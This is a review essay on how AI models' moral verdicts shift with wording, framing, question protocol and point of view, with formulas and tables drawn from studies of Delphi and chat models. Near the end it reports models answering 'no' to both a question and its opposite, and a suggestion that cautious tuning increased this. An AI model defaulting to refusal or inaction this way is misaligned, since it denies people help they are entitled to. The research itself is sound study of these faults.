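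The analogy assumes a right answer, which ethics may lack. The predictor is clearly bad at arithmetic because 16 is the right answer whatever people say, but Lazar, Kilov and Snoswell, who helped write both papers, deny that most hard moral questions have a usable right answer. The analogy also depends on whose answers the system predicts. To predict a good mathematician's answers to new problems, it would probably have to do some mathematics. Still, a high score for matching people's judgments isn't enough to show that a model reasons well, because it might have earned the score by matching their errors.

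Kilov, Hendy and colleagues put the distinction to the test in two experiments. They asked six language models to list the morally relevant features of a case, weigh them, give reasons, reach a conclusion and name any further information they would want. In each experiment, a separate group of about 590 people recruited online then compared pairs of answers, some from models and some from people without philosophical training. A statistical model turned the choices into a score $\beta$ for each source, with the human answers set to zero:

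$$P(\text{A preferred to B}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\beta_A - \beta_B)}}$$

On 12 cases from published datasets, no model did significantly worse than people on any measure. GPT-4o had the best score for finding the relevant features, 0.33, which means that assessors would prefer its answer to the human one about 58% of the time. Kilov, Hendy and colleagues then wrote 12 new cases that used less morally loaded language and mixed the relevant facts with irrelevant ones. On these, three of the six models did significantly worse than people at finding the relevant features. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the lowest score, −0.35, which means that assessors would prefer its answer about 41% of the time.

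The change is in the direction the researchers predicted, but it is modest, and the experiments differed in other ways. Most assessors lived in North America in one experiment and in Britain in the other, and the models may have seen the published cases during training. The researchers also picked the best of several human answers to each case but used each model's first answer. Professional philosophers, whom they added to the second experiment, did no better than other people. Perhaps the philosophers were no better at these cases, or perhaps lay assessors couldn't recognize better reasoning. If they couldn't, the experiment measured which reasoning people like, which is uncomfortably close to predicting popular judgments again.

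*Critical or Compliant?* (2025) gives some support to the second explanation. In its study, people read a model's moral reasoning, into which the researchers had sometimes inserted errors. Readers' trust depended more on whether they agreed with the verdict than on whether they noticed an error, and they were worse at noticing omissions than contradictions. Short scenarios tend to omit relevant circumstances, and an adviser that gives reasons may not help its users notice what is missing.

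Responses can be scored against explicit criteria instead of by popularity. In *MoReBench* (2025), people write specific criteria for each case. A response can earn credit for avoiding unwarranted assumptions about background conditions, or for naming a fact that would change the conclusion. This rewards some of what Delphi's format ruled out, but the result depends on whether the criteria writers thought of everything that matters.

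Even when a model gives good reasons, it may be copying the surface of moral reasoning without having stable commitments. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) calls this the "facsimile problem", a term from a 2026 article in *Nature* by Haas and colleagues. Snoswell and colleagues found no paper in their survey that checked whether a model's stated justification had actually produced its verdict. Passing such a check still wouldn't settle who is responsible for the advice. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that current models lack moral competence if the term requires responsibility and concern for others. Talat and colleagues found much the same gap in Delphi.

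The newest results are more favourable to the models. Kilov, Guyot and colleagues had GPT-5.4 generate 4,532 short cases, selected 1,000 of them, and added three kinds of noise: short emotional stories, irrelevant details and unrelated chat histories. They asked eight models from 2026, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, to list the morally relevant features of each case with and without the noise. A separate program measured how similar the lists were in meaning, with 1 as the maximum score. The averages ranged from 0.80 to 0.86, compared with 0.57 to 0.69 for lists about unrelated cases.

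This method needs neither crowdworkers' verdicts nor a correct answer, so it avoids much of the trouble with averaging. But the comparison with unrelated cases is an easy test to pass, and the added details often changed how many features a model listed. Kilov, Guyot and colleagues read that as a change of format but can't rule out a change of moral content. They also note that a model giving the same generic list every time would get a perfect score. The method works only if the added details are irrelevant, and two experts had to judge that by reading a sample of the cases.

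## When a change of wording should change the verdict

Anyone testing a moral verdict system for brittleness must first decide which details matter morally. That decision also determines which of Delphi's changed verdicts were errors. Saving a child was a good reason to change the verdict on killing a bear, but the murderer's strong wish to kill was no reason to change the verdict on murder.

### Three kinds of edit

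| Kind of edit | Example | Effect on a sound verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral wording, which leaves the relevant facts alone | Torturing a cat "in secret" / "if others don't see it" | None |
| A relevant fact | Killing a bear "to save a child" | May change it |
| A doubtful claim, or the speaker's attitude | Driving after a few beers "because it hurts no-one"; murder "if I really want to" | Normally none |

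"To save a child" adds a relevant fact. On almost any moral view, saving a child's life counts in favour of an act, and killing an attacking bear could plausibly save one. The phrase gives only the agent's purpose, and the agent might be mistaken, but nothing in the scenario suggests that.

A fact can be relevant without changing the verdict. Saving your child is a relevant reason to explode a nuclear bomb, but it is far too weak to justify doing so. A test of sensitivity should therefore use only pairs in which the added fact is enough to change the verdict.

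"If it makes everyone happy" is a doubtful claim when the act is grave. "Everyone" includes the victims, so no real genocide could meet the condition, and the best answer to a user who adds it would say so. Delphi's format doesn't allow this answer, but "it's wrong" is much closer to it than "it's okay". This holds even if the user means the phrase only as a supposition, as philosophers often do, though someone who thinks that only happiness matters might approve of almost anything on that supposition. With "playing loud music at a party", the same condition could easily be true and would matter.

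"Without apologizing" is harder to classify. It is relevant when someone steps on another person's foot. But people almost never apologize when making pancakes, and the omission makes the act no worse, so with "making pancakes" the phrase belongs with neutral wording. The best argument against this, from AI Weirdness, is that people mention a missing apology only when somebody expected one. But then the relevant fact is an earlier offence that the scenario leaves out. A person would probably ask what had happened. A system that has to answer at once has little reason to assume an offence and judge making pancakes wrong because of it.

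The same phrase can be relevant to one act and irrelevant to another, so a tester has to judge each combination of phrase and act separately.

### Two rates

A single score can't measure both invariance and sensitivity. A tester can measure invariance with pairs of scenarios that differ only in irrelevant wording, and sensitivity with pairs that differ in a fact that should change the verdict.

$$\text{flip rate} = \frac{\text{irrelevant pairs with different verdicts}}{\text{all irrelevant pairs}}$$

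$$\text{correct-change rate} = \frac{\text{relevant pairs with both verdicts right}}{\text{all relevant pairs}}$$

A perfect system would have a flip rate of 0% and a correct-change rate of 100%. The correct-change rate counts a change only when both verdicts are right, because a system might change its verdict in the wrong direction, for instance by condemning a killing only when it saves a child.

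Suppose there are 100 irrelevant pairs, in which both versions describe something wrong, and 100 relevant pairs, in which only one does. The table compares three simple systems. The last one condemns every sentence that doesn't contain a pleasant phrase. Such a phrase appears in one version of 40 irrelevant pairs and in the acceptable version of 80 relevant pairs.

| System | Flips on 100 irrelevant pairs | Correct changes on 100 relevant pairs | Right verdicts out of 400 |
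|---|---|---|---|
| Always returns "it's wrong" | 0 | 0 | 300 |
| Guesses at random | About 50 | About 25 | About 200 |
| Approves of pleasant phrases | 40 | 80 | 340 |

The system that always returns "it's wrong" has a perfect flip rate and gets 75% of its verdicts right, but it never changes its verdict when it should. The system that approves of pleasant phrases reaches 85%, although an irrelevant phrase often wrongly changes its verdict. Ranking the two systems by accuracy alone would put this one first, but ranking them by flip rate alone would reverse the order.

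It is more informative to report doubtful claims about grave acts separately from the first set, even though the verdict should stay the same in both. A verdict that flips between two paraphrases suggests that the system did not detect their shared meaning, while one that flips after "because it hurts no-one" is added suggests that the system relied on a doubtful claim. These two faults might need quite different repairs.

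### Allowing for the noise floor

Chat models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same model may output that an act is wrong on one run and acceptable on the next. The rate at which its verdicts differ on identical input is its noise floor. A program that always prints its most probable answer has a noise floor of zero as long as nobody updates it.

Let $p$ be the probability that a model condemns the original scenario, and let $q$ be the probability that it condemns the reworded one. Two separate answers to the original disagree with probability $2p(1-p)$, and two answers to the reworded version disagree with probability $2q(1-q)$. One answer to each version gives

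$$P(\text{flip}) = p(1-q) + q(1-p)$$

Subtracting the average of the two noise floors leaves $(p-q)^2$, which is zero exactly when the rewording has no effect.

If $p$ and $q$ are both 0.6, the two versions get different verdicts 48% of the time, even though the new wording has no effect. If $p$ is 0.9 and $q$ is 0.6, the wording does have an effect, yet the verdicts differ less often, 42% of the time. The noise floors in this second case are 18% and 48%, which average 33%, so only 9 points of the 42% flip rate come from the wording.

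Nine points is also a poor description of a fall from 90% to 60%. If the tester can run enough queries, it is better to put each version to the model many times and compare the proportions directly. The tester can then see that the rewording made the model much less likely to condemn the act, though it would still do so more often than not.

### Who decides what is relevant

To calculate a flip rate, the tester has to decide that two texts deserve the same verdict, but not which verdict is right. People who disagree about executing murderers can agree that "the death penalty" and "capital punishment" should get the same answer. Calculating the correct-change rate takes more moral judgment because the tester must know the right verdict on both versions.

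Even a change of name can be contentious. "Having an abortion" and "aborting a baby" describe the same procedure, but some opponents of abortion would say that "baby" conveys the most important fact about it, while their critics would call that claim doubtful. A tester who scores the change between the two phrases as neutral takes a side, or at least seems to.

Developers who believe in better training can let annotators decide relevance by majority vote, as they already do for verdicts. The two rates then measure agreement with those annotators, which is a sensible target for a system meant to describe their opinions. A particularist would reject any fixed list of irrelevant phrases, because holism implies that a phrase's effect may vary from case to case. Judging each pair separately avoids this objection, though a particularist could still argue that the texts leave out too much for anyone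 to know whether an added fact is enough.

Talat and colleagues could point out that the answer key is a set of moral judgments, so a developer who uses it to correct a system can't claim to be only describing opinion. They would want to know who wrote the key and who is accountable for it. The flip rate suits the reasonableness standard of Snoswell and colleagues, since neither requires each hard question to have one correct answer.

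People's opinions about what is morally relevant might be steadier than their verdicts. *Are intuitions about moral relevance susceptible to framing effects?* (Andow, 2018) tested this in a series of experiments. Dabbagh's *Intuitions about moral relevance* reports that changes of framing did not affect these opinions, but that a worrying proportion of people disagreed about what was relevant. A tester who asks a panel what is relevant would therefore have less reason to worry about the wording of the question than about who is on the panel.

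### How much wording changes people's judgments

A framing effect occurs when an apparently irrelevant difference in presentation changes people's answers. In *Influence of wording and framing effects on moral intuitions*, Petrinovich and O'Neill (1996) found such effects in moral dilemmas. People were more likely to agree with diverting a trolley when the text described this as saving five workers than when it described it as killing one, although the outcome was the same. The order of the dilemmas also affected answers in one series, built around a single kind of dilemma, but had no major effect in two others. Petrinovich and O'Neill concluded that the effects were not always large and did not always appear.

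Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015), in *Philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection*, tested 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Each person rated two versions of the trolley case, in random order, on a scale from 1 (extremely morally good) to 7 (extremely morally bad). In one version someone diverts the vehicle with a switch, and in the other someone pushes or drops a person into its path.

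The participants also chose between two rescue programmes. In one version, a disease is expected to kill 800 people. The first programme saves 200 of them for certain. The second has a one-in-four chance of saving all 800 and otherwise saves nobody, so it also saves 200 on average. Other participants read the same choice with the numbers given as deaths. People usually prefer the certain programme when they read about lives saved and the gamble when they read about deaths.

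Schwitzgebel and Cushman gave the philosophers several advantages. The cases closely resembled famous ones that most of them would recognise. Half of the participants had to wait 15 seconds before answering each case and were told to consider arguments on both sides and other ways of describing it. None of this helped the philosophers, who showed substantial effects of both wording and order, no smaller than those in the comparison group. The effects were also no smaller among people who claimed expertise on these issues or reported a stable opinion beforehand. A guest post on Daily Nous, *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, reports that later work has confirmed the findings about philosophers.

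These results may not show that human moral judgment is as unreliable as Delphi's. Demaree-Cotton (2016) argues in *Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?* that a statistically significant effect may change only a few judgments. She estimates how many by subtracting one group's percentage from the other's. In one study by Haidt and Baron, a man lies about a defect in the car he is selling. Among participants who read first about lying to a stranger, 88% judged lying to a friend worse, compared with 66% of those who read about the friend first. By her method, the order decided the answer for 22% of people, and the other 78% would have answered the same way in either order.

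She did this for a range of published experiments. In those with a significant effect, an average of 80% of judgments would have stayed the same, with a range of 60% to 96%. She left out the experiment by Petrinovich and O'Neill because its participants said what they would choose, not what was morally right.

Her calculation gives the smallest number of changes consistent with the results. If wording pushes some people one way and others the opposite way, the changes partly cancel out. With percentages of 88 and 66, anywhere from 22% to 46% of people could be changing their answer. To find the real number, researchers have to give both versions to the same people. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2021), in *Moral framing effects within subjects*, did this for four kinds of framing effect and concluded that there was stronger evidence than before that some moral judgments are unreliable. *Reliable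 but not home free?*, published in 2016 as a reply to the claim that moral intuitions are mostly stable, adds that framing can also change how strongly people hold a judgment they keep.

Some of the supposed errors may not be errors. In a case from Tobia, Buckwalter and Stich, someone can save a group of captives by shooting one of them. Among people without philosophical training, 19% thought that "you" would be obliged to shoot, but 53% thought that "Jim" would be. Among philosophers, the figures were 36% for "you" and 9% for "Jim". Demaree-Cotton doubts that the change of person is irrelevant, because readers know much more about their own motives and abilities than about Jim's. But this does not easily explain why the two groups reacted in opposite ways.

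Judging by the human figures, a flip rate of zero would be an unusually high standard for hard dilemmas. The figures do much less to excuse Delphi's worst flips, because the experiments don't suggest that a fifth of people would approve of genocide after reading that it creates jobs. Demaree-Cotton notes that the experiments mostly used strange cases with no obvious answer. She expects weaker effects where people hold strong views, though she says this needs testing.

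### How context moved 22 language models

Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, compared language models with people on scenarios with added context. They started from a collection of difficult dilemmas based on Bernard Gert's moral rules, which Delphi-Hybrid also drew on. They kept only dilemmas with two possible actions, exactly one of which breaks the rule. GPT-4o wrote the variations, and the researchers reviewed them by hand.

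| Version | Hostage example |
|---|---|
| Base | A gang is holding hostages, and killing its leader is the only way to save them |
| Consequentialist | Adds that the killing could prevent innocent deaths and further crimes |
| Emotional | Adds the hostages' terrified screams and pleas on a recording |
| Relational | Replaces the hostages with "your family" |

The final set had 302 base scenarios, with 269 consequentialist, 138 emotional and 178 relational variations. The 22 models came from Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral, DeepSeek and Alibaba, and the newest, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, dated from late 2025. To allow for noise, Sauter and Schirmer collected 60 answers to every version, using three forms of the question, both orders of the two actions, and ten repetitions of each. They then measured how much the variation $v(x)$ raised the proportion of answers that chose the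 rule-breaking action $a^*$:

$$\text{shift} = P(a^* \mid v(x)) - P(a^* \mid x)$$

On the base scenarios, 19 of the 22 models usually followed the rule. When the researchers added context, nearly all of them moved towards breaking it, mostly by 5 to 15 percentage points. Models that were stricter at the start moved about as far as the others.

For comparison, 132 people answered 20 of the scenarios, each seeing only one version of any scenario. Their average shifts, in percentage points, were similar in size to the models', but the three variations ranked in a different order. The model averages below come from the 108 scenarios that had all three variations.

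| Group | Consequentialist | Emotional | Relational |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 8.3 | 10.5 | 12.2 |
| 15 open models | 11.1 | 5.8 | 4.8 |
| 7 closed models | 9.1 | 7.7 | 6.3 |

Models responded most to an explicit statement of the benefits, while people responded most to a personal relationship. The human participants were told to go with their gut feeling, which may have strengthened their reaction to family and suffering. They were also mostly young and European.

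A model's average shift can be similar to people's even when its verdicts change on different scenarios. GPT-4o mini agreed with people most often on the base scenarios, at 65%. OpenHermes-2.5-Mistral-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, agreed on only 35%, but its shifts followed people's more closely for two of the three kinds of variation. Its correlations with the human shifts were 0.52 for consequentialist variations, 0.61 for emotional ones and 0.18 for relational ones. For GPT-5.1, all three correlations were close to zero.

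Sauter and Schirmer conclude that a model can match people's initial judgments without responding to context as people do. The conclusion is plausible, but 20 scenarios are very few for such comparisons. With so few, a correlation must reach about 0.45 to be unlikely to be due to chance, and only 6 of the 66 correlations did.

The mismatch between people and models is clearer in individual scenarios. One asked whether to ban a controversial user from a social media platform. When the text mentioned the harm a ban would prevent, people's judgments shifted moderately, while some models reversed their answers completely. When a scenario included an explicit command, such as a military order to stand down while civilians were in danger, added context changed people's judgments a great deal and models' judgments hardly at all.

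It is unclear how many of these shifts were correct. The hostages' screams arguably only describe vividly a fear that readers would already assume, in which case both people and models were responding to irrelevant wording. Someone who thinks the degree of suffering matters would say the same shifts were responses to a morally relevant detail. The relational variation does add a fact, but strict impartialists deny that a victim's relationship to you makes killing more acceptable. The consequentialist clause mostly repeats a benefit that readers could have worked out, though people respond to that too. According to the Psychonomic Society's *When more information leads to greater willingness to sacrifice*, Kusev and colleagues found that spelling out the full implications of trolley cases affected how people weighed their choices.

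The experiment therefore measures neither rate. It has no answer key for counting correct changes and, as Sauter and Schirmer acknowledge, no morally irrelevant edits for comparison. Every variation was also meant to favour breaking the rule, so a model that shifted towards breaking it whenever text was added would have looked sensitive to context. The relational results are some evidence against this explanation, because most models still shifted even though those variations were on average less than two words longer than the base scenarios.

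Sauter and Schirmer could also adjust how strongly one model, Llama-3.1-8B, responded to context. They recorded the model's internal activity for base scenarios and for their variations, averaged the differences, and added or subtracted the result while the model was answering. Adding it made the model's answers shift more with context, and subtracting enough of it removed or even reversed the shifts. The model's scores on general tests fell by only one to three points. Sauter and Schirmer suggest that a legal system might need less sensitivity to context and a personal assistant more. But they warn against treating human judgment as the ideal, partly because people tend to favour those close to them.

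## Has the brittleness shrunk in later models?

Delphi was a small, specialised model by today's standards, so its faults may have been those of an early system. The evidence only partly supports the prediction that stronger general models would lose these faults without anyone correcting particular phrases. Chat models from 2025 mostly kept their verdicts when researchers changed a trivial detail of a story, but switched much more often when researchers changed who told the story or how the verdict was requested. Some models from 2026 still give contradictory answers to a question and its opposite.

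### An early method based on paraphrases

*Measuring Moral Inconsistencies in Large Language Models* (2024) took 10,000 moral questions from an existing collection and generated paraphrases of each. A model answered every version and stated the rule of thumb behind its answer. In *SaGE*, Bonagiri and colleagues (2024) used the same idea to define a consistency score:

$$\text{SaGE} = 1 - \frac{I}{\log n}$$

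Here $n$ is the number of rules the model gave for one question, and $I$ is a scaled entropy, which is larger when the rules differ more in meaning. A score near 1 means the model gave much the same rule each time.

The 2024 tests found the models inconsistent, but their score compares rules rather than verdicts, so it doesn't show how often verdicts flip. Programs that measure similarity of meaning can also rate "it's okay to lie" as quite close to "it's not okay to lie".

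### Eleven edits to 2,939 quarrels

A larger study, *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026), counted changed verdicts directly. The researchers collected 2,939 posts from January to March 2025 on r/AmItheAsshole, a Reddit forum about quarrels, which was also a source of situations for Delphi's training. The dates made it less likely that the models had seen the posts in training.

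Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, edited each post in eleven ways:

- Three surface edits removed a sentence, changed a trivial detail or added an irrelevant one.
- Six persuasive edits added a line meant to push the blame towards the narrator or away from them, such as "Most people I talked to say I overreacted".
- Two edits changed the point of view. One retold the post as a first-person dilemma without any reference to Reddit, and the other retold it in the third person, about "the main person".

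Four chat models judged whether the narrator, the other party, everybody or nobody was at fault, with a fifth option for missing information. Each model judged every original post three times, and its most common verdict became the reference. It then judged each edited post once, for 129,156 judgments in all. The table shows how often these differed from the reference.

| Model | Surface edits | Persuasive edits | Point of view | Noise floor |
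|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 7.3% | 12.1% | 17.2% | 3.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 7.1% | 10.7% | 22.8% | 6.2% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 8.2% | 10.6% | 27.0% | 13.4% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 7.6% | 10.0% | 30.2% | 9.8% |
| All four | 7.5% | 10.8% | 24.3% | 8.3% |

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that the effect of surface edits is largely noise, because 7.5% lies within the range of the noise floors. That is a little too generous to the models. Their noise floor is the share of posts on which three runs did not all agree, whereas a flip compares one new answer with the majority of three. If a model gives one verdict with probability $p$ and another with probability $q = 1 - p$, the two rates are

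$$P(\text{three runs not identical}) = 3pq$$

$$P(\text{new answer differs from majority}) = pq(1 + 4pq)$$

With $p = 0.9$, the first is 27% and the second is 12%. The second is always between a third and two thirds of the first, so noise alone should produce a flip rate of roughly 3% to 5.5% across the four models. For GPT-4.1, noise should produce at most 2.6%, but the actual rate was 7.3%, so surface edits evidently changed some verdicts, though not many.

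Some of those changes may have been reasonable. One surface edit removed the narrator's height, age and weight from a post about body image, where those details could easily matter. Two reviewers checked 100 edited posts. Both found that every edit preserved the core conflict, but one noticed unintended changes in 19 posts and the other in 8.

The flip rate for point of view is far above any plausible noise, but it doesn't measure point of view alone, because the instructions changed along with the story. The instructions for the original posts mentioned the subreddit and used its labels, such as "YTA" for "You're the Asshole", while those for the retold posts left out the subreddit and used labels such as "At_Fault". A fairer test would have used neutral labels throughout. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva also acknowledge that retelling a story can subtly change how deliberate an act seems, which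 may be morally relevant.

Across all eleven edits, the verdict flipped 12.4% of the time, and 58% of those flips changed the answer a narrator would care about most, which is whether they were to blame at all. The other flips left that answer unchanged, for example by going from blaming only the narrator to blaming everybody. A system with just two verdicts, "you were wrong" and "you weren't", would therefore have flipped about 7% of the time.

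Edits changed a model's verdict most often on posts where its answers already varied without any edit. This held for all four models, although the study's abstract gives correlations of 0.37 to 0.71 and the body gives 0.23 to 0.49. Verdicts that blamed nobody or everybody flipped more often than those that blamed one side. The study reports both 30.2% and 54.0% as the flip rate for "no one at fault", so the ranking is safer to use than the figures.

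### A claim of innocence that backfired

In one post, the narrator's girlfriend often had severe anxiety after drinking caffeine. When she asked for a cup of Earl Grey, the narrator asked if she was sure and gently tried to talk her out of it. She felt judged. The narrator ended the post by asking whether it was wrong to question her decision.

Three of the four models found nobody at fault, and the fourth blamed the girlfriend. After a persuasive edit replaced the closing question with "I don't think I did anything wrong here," three models blamed the narrator. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's explanation described the narrator as "paternalistic", though the narrator's actions were the same in both versions.

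This was an extreme example of a general tendency. Adding a claim of innocence raised the share of verdicts that blamed only the narrator by 1.9 percentage points. Together, the three edits meant to clear the narrator turned 1,404 verdicts towards blaming the narrator and 938 the other way. The edits meant to increase blame worked as intended, turning 1,931 verdicts towards blame and 601 away from it.

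Van Nuenen and Sachdeva suggest that the models treat self-criticism as honest and self-defence as suspicious. But the edits often removed text too. Gemini had instructions to delete lines that contradicted the new claim, and one published example lost the sentence "I felt bad for blowing up". A narrator who shows no remorse may deserve a harsher verdict than one who does. In the tea case, the edit removed a question in which the narrator showed some self-doubt, so the claim of innocence may not be the only reason the verdict flipped.

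Delphi's visitors, by contrast, won approval by stating good effects, and sometimes just a strong desire. A chat model that blames people for defending their own actions has learned something more complicated than "favourable words make acts okay". Even so, the speaker's opinion of an act is normally no reason to change the verdict on it. None of the eleven edits added a good effect, such as creating jobs, so the study didn't test the kind of phrase that made Delphi notorious.

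### Asking for the verdict differently

The same four models also judged 100 unedited posts under different protocols. In the standard protocol, the user's message contained the instructions and the post, and the model gave its verdict before its explanation. In one alternative, the model gave its explanation first. In another, the instructions were in the system prompt. In the third, the model received the post without instructions, and a separate model sorted the free-form replies into the five verdicts.

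| Model | Explanation first | Instructions in system prompt | Free-form reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 21% | 39% | 47% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 13% | 11% | 53% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 27% | 19% | 51% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 30% | 21% | 69% |
| All four | 22.8% | 22.5% | 55.0% |

None of these changes added a fact about the quarrel. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that the protocol matters more than anything they changed in the stories, but their sample makes that comparison less certain. They used GPT-4.1's answers to choose 25 posts for each of four verdicts. Blaming the other party was the most stable verdict, and it made up 55.6% of verdicts across all the posts but only a quarter of the sample. The protocol test therefore used posts whose verdicts were unusually easy to flip, and its flip rates would probably be lower on an ordinary set.

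The differences between models are harder to dismiss, because all four judged the same posts. GPT-4.1 was the most consistent when given the same prompt again, yet moving the instructions changed 39% of its verdicts. A user who asked it the same question three times would usually get the same answer and might wrongly conclude that the answer didn't depend on how the developer set up the prompt.

Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that an even smaller change, relabelling two options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)", affected models' answers. They argue that earlier conclusions about models' moral judgments do not hold because the way the options were presented biased those conclusions.

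Models withheld a verdict on 21% of the unedited posts when they replied in free form. They did so on only 0.2% when they gave the explanation first and 2% when the instructions were in the system prompt, although both protocols allowed them to answer that information was missing. Verdicts that blamed only the narrator fell from 38.2% under the standard protocol to 9.2% in free-form replies, which tended to offer sympathy and practical advice instead. Many people probably use chat models this way, describing a quarrel without asking for a ruling.

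The 55% and 21% are probably both too high, because the model that sorted the replies was unreliable. On a validation sample with extra ambiguous replies, it labeled 40% as having no verdict, while two human raters did so for 15% to 19%. It agreed with one rater 48% of the time and the other 56%, and the raters agreed with each other 68% of the time. Agreement was much better on the simpler question of whether a reply blamed the narrator at all. On that question, free-form replies cleared the narrator in 775 cases where the standard protocol had assigned blame and did the reverse in only 100, so some of the change in verdicts must be real.

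### Whether reasoning steadies the verdict

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva tested four reasoning models, which write out a long chain of intermediate steps before answering. These steps might help a model work out what happened in a quarrel and be influenced less by where the instructions were. Under the three protocols with fixed answers, o3-mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking, DeepSeek R1 and QwQ-32B had an overall flip rate of 19.4%, a little below the 22% to 28% for ordinary models.

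The fairest comparisons use the same underlying model with and without reasoning. Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave the same verdict under all three protocols on 67.8% of posts without extended thinking and 69.2% with it. DeepSeek V3 was consistent on 58.6% of posts, and R1, its reasoning version, on 61.3%. OpenAI's o3-mini was consistent on 78.4%, compared with 58.9% for GPT-4.1, but those two models differ in more than their reasoning.

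The written reasoning sometimes included a check, such as reconsidering the first impression or making the best case for the other side. Posts that prompted a check under every protocol got a consistent verdict only 37.9% of the time, compared with 76.2% for posts that never prompted one. Hard posts probably caused both the checking and the disagreement, since the models usually checked their reasoning on the same posts. The gap therefore doesn't show that checking does harm.

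### Answering "no" to both questions

Asking the opposite question is a stricter test, because a consistent model has to change its answer. In *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) put pairs of opposite questions to GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 and Claude 3.5 and compared the answers with people's. 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* gives the example of a roommate who needs help while you are on an important call. A model may answer no when asked whether you should leave the call to help, and no again when asked whether you should stay on the call rather than help.

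Cheung and colleagues found two biases in the models. The first is omission bias, a preference for doing nothing. The models chose the altruistic option about half the time when it required action and 99.25% of the time when it didn't, while people chose it about half the time in either case. The second is a tendency to answer "no" however the question is worded. On everyday dilemmas modelled on Reddit posts, rewording the question to swap the meanings of yes and no shifted people's answers by 4.6 percentage points on average and the models' answers by 9.8 to 33.7 points.

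Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, found that models leaned towards "no", despite also expecting that they might favour "yes", as people sometimes do in surveys. Replacing the neutral options A and B with "yes" and "no" in English raised the number of answers equivalent to "no" by 31% to 203%, depending on the model.

Cheung and colleagues suspect that developers introduced or strengthened these biases when they tuned the models to behave well. If they are right, later training can add brittleness as well as remove it. Training a chat model to be cautious may have given it a new tendency to answer "no" that was unrelated to the case.

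Lee, Song and colleagues (2026), in *OMIT the Action*, tested 13 models for omission bias with 218 pairs of scenarios. In one pair, you have hit a deer with your car, and a friend knows how to end its suffering. In the first version, the friend is waiting for your decision, and the question is whether you will have them kill the deer. In the second, the friend is about to kill it, and the question is whether you will stop them. A model that answers "no" to both leaves the deer suffering in the first version and lets it die in the second, so Lee and colleagues count this as omission bias.

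| Model | "No" to both | "Yes" to both | Consistent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 55.0% | 0.9% | 44.0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 29.8% | 4.6% | 65.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49.1% | 5.0% | 45.9% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 11.0% | 4.6% | 84.4% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 27.4% | 8.4% | 64.2% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 16.5% | 1.4% | 82.1% |
| GPT-4o | 6.0% | 8.7% | 85.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.9% | 0.5% | 81.7% |
| Grok 4.3 | 11.9% | 14.7% | 73.4% |

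In each of the three families, the larger model was much more consistent, which is the best evidence here that stronger models are less brittle. Being newer didn't help in the same way, since the two most consistent of the 13 models, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, were both from 2024.

These percentages overstate how often the bias would appear in ordinary use, because Lee and colleagues kept scenarios on which simulated supporters of different moral theories disagreed. The eight models in their main test answered "no" to both questions in 30% of the chosen pairs, but in only about 17% of a random sample. Some "no" answers may also be defensible. Someone who thinks it isn't their place to decide the deer's fate could refuse both to give the order and to interfere.

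Lee and colleagues then tried four ways of reducing the bias through the prompt. Asking the eight models to think step by step cut the rate of answering "no" to both from 30.0% to 14.0%, but the rate of answering "yes" to both rose from 6.2% to 14.3%, so consistency improved only from 63.7% to 71.7%. Asking for a general moral principle first had a similar but smaller effect. The other two methods made things worse. When the models were asked to imagine the reversed situation before giving a final answer, the rate of answering "no" to both rose to 56.7%. Lee and colleagues suggest that this prompt made the models commit to a tentative answer too early and then produce reasoning to support it.

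### Models released in 2026

Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, tested ten models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, including Claude Opus 5, Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Luna. Varying the amount of reasoning gave 23 configurations, which together answered 1.35 million questions about 20 established moral dilemmas. Huang kept the stories the same and varied only the question and the form of the answer.

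Suppose a dilemma asks about sacrificing one person to save several. Let $p_Y$ be the probability that the model supports the sacrifice when "yes" means support ("Do you approve?"), and let $p_N$ be the probability that it supports it when "no" means support ("Do you oppose?"). The bias is then

$$d = p_Y - p_N$$

A consistent model has a bias of 0. A model that always answers "no" has a bias of −1, because "no" counts against the sacrifice on the first question and for it on the second.

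With its reasoning turned off, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a bias of −0.91 when the prompt listed "yes" before "no". That figure mixes a preference for the word "no" with a preference for whichever answer comes last. Huang separated them by reversing the order:

$$d_{\text{word}} = \tfrac{1}{2}(d_1 + d_2), \qquad d_{\text{position}} = \tfrac{1}{2}(d_1 - d_2)$$

Here $d_1$ is the bias when "yes" came first and $d_2$ is the bias when "no" came first. For Sonnet 4.5, the word contributed −0.70 and the position −0.21, which implies a bias of about −0.49 when "no" came first. Huang could not decode all of this model's answers, so the exact values are less certain than the direction of the bias.

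The same model answered "no" to both questions in only 17.9% of the pairs that Lee and colleagues used. The dilemmas and questions differed, so the results don't conflict, but they show that one test can't establish how strongly a model is biased towards "no".

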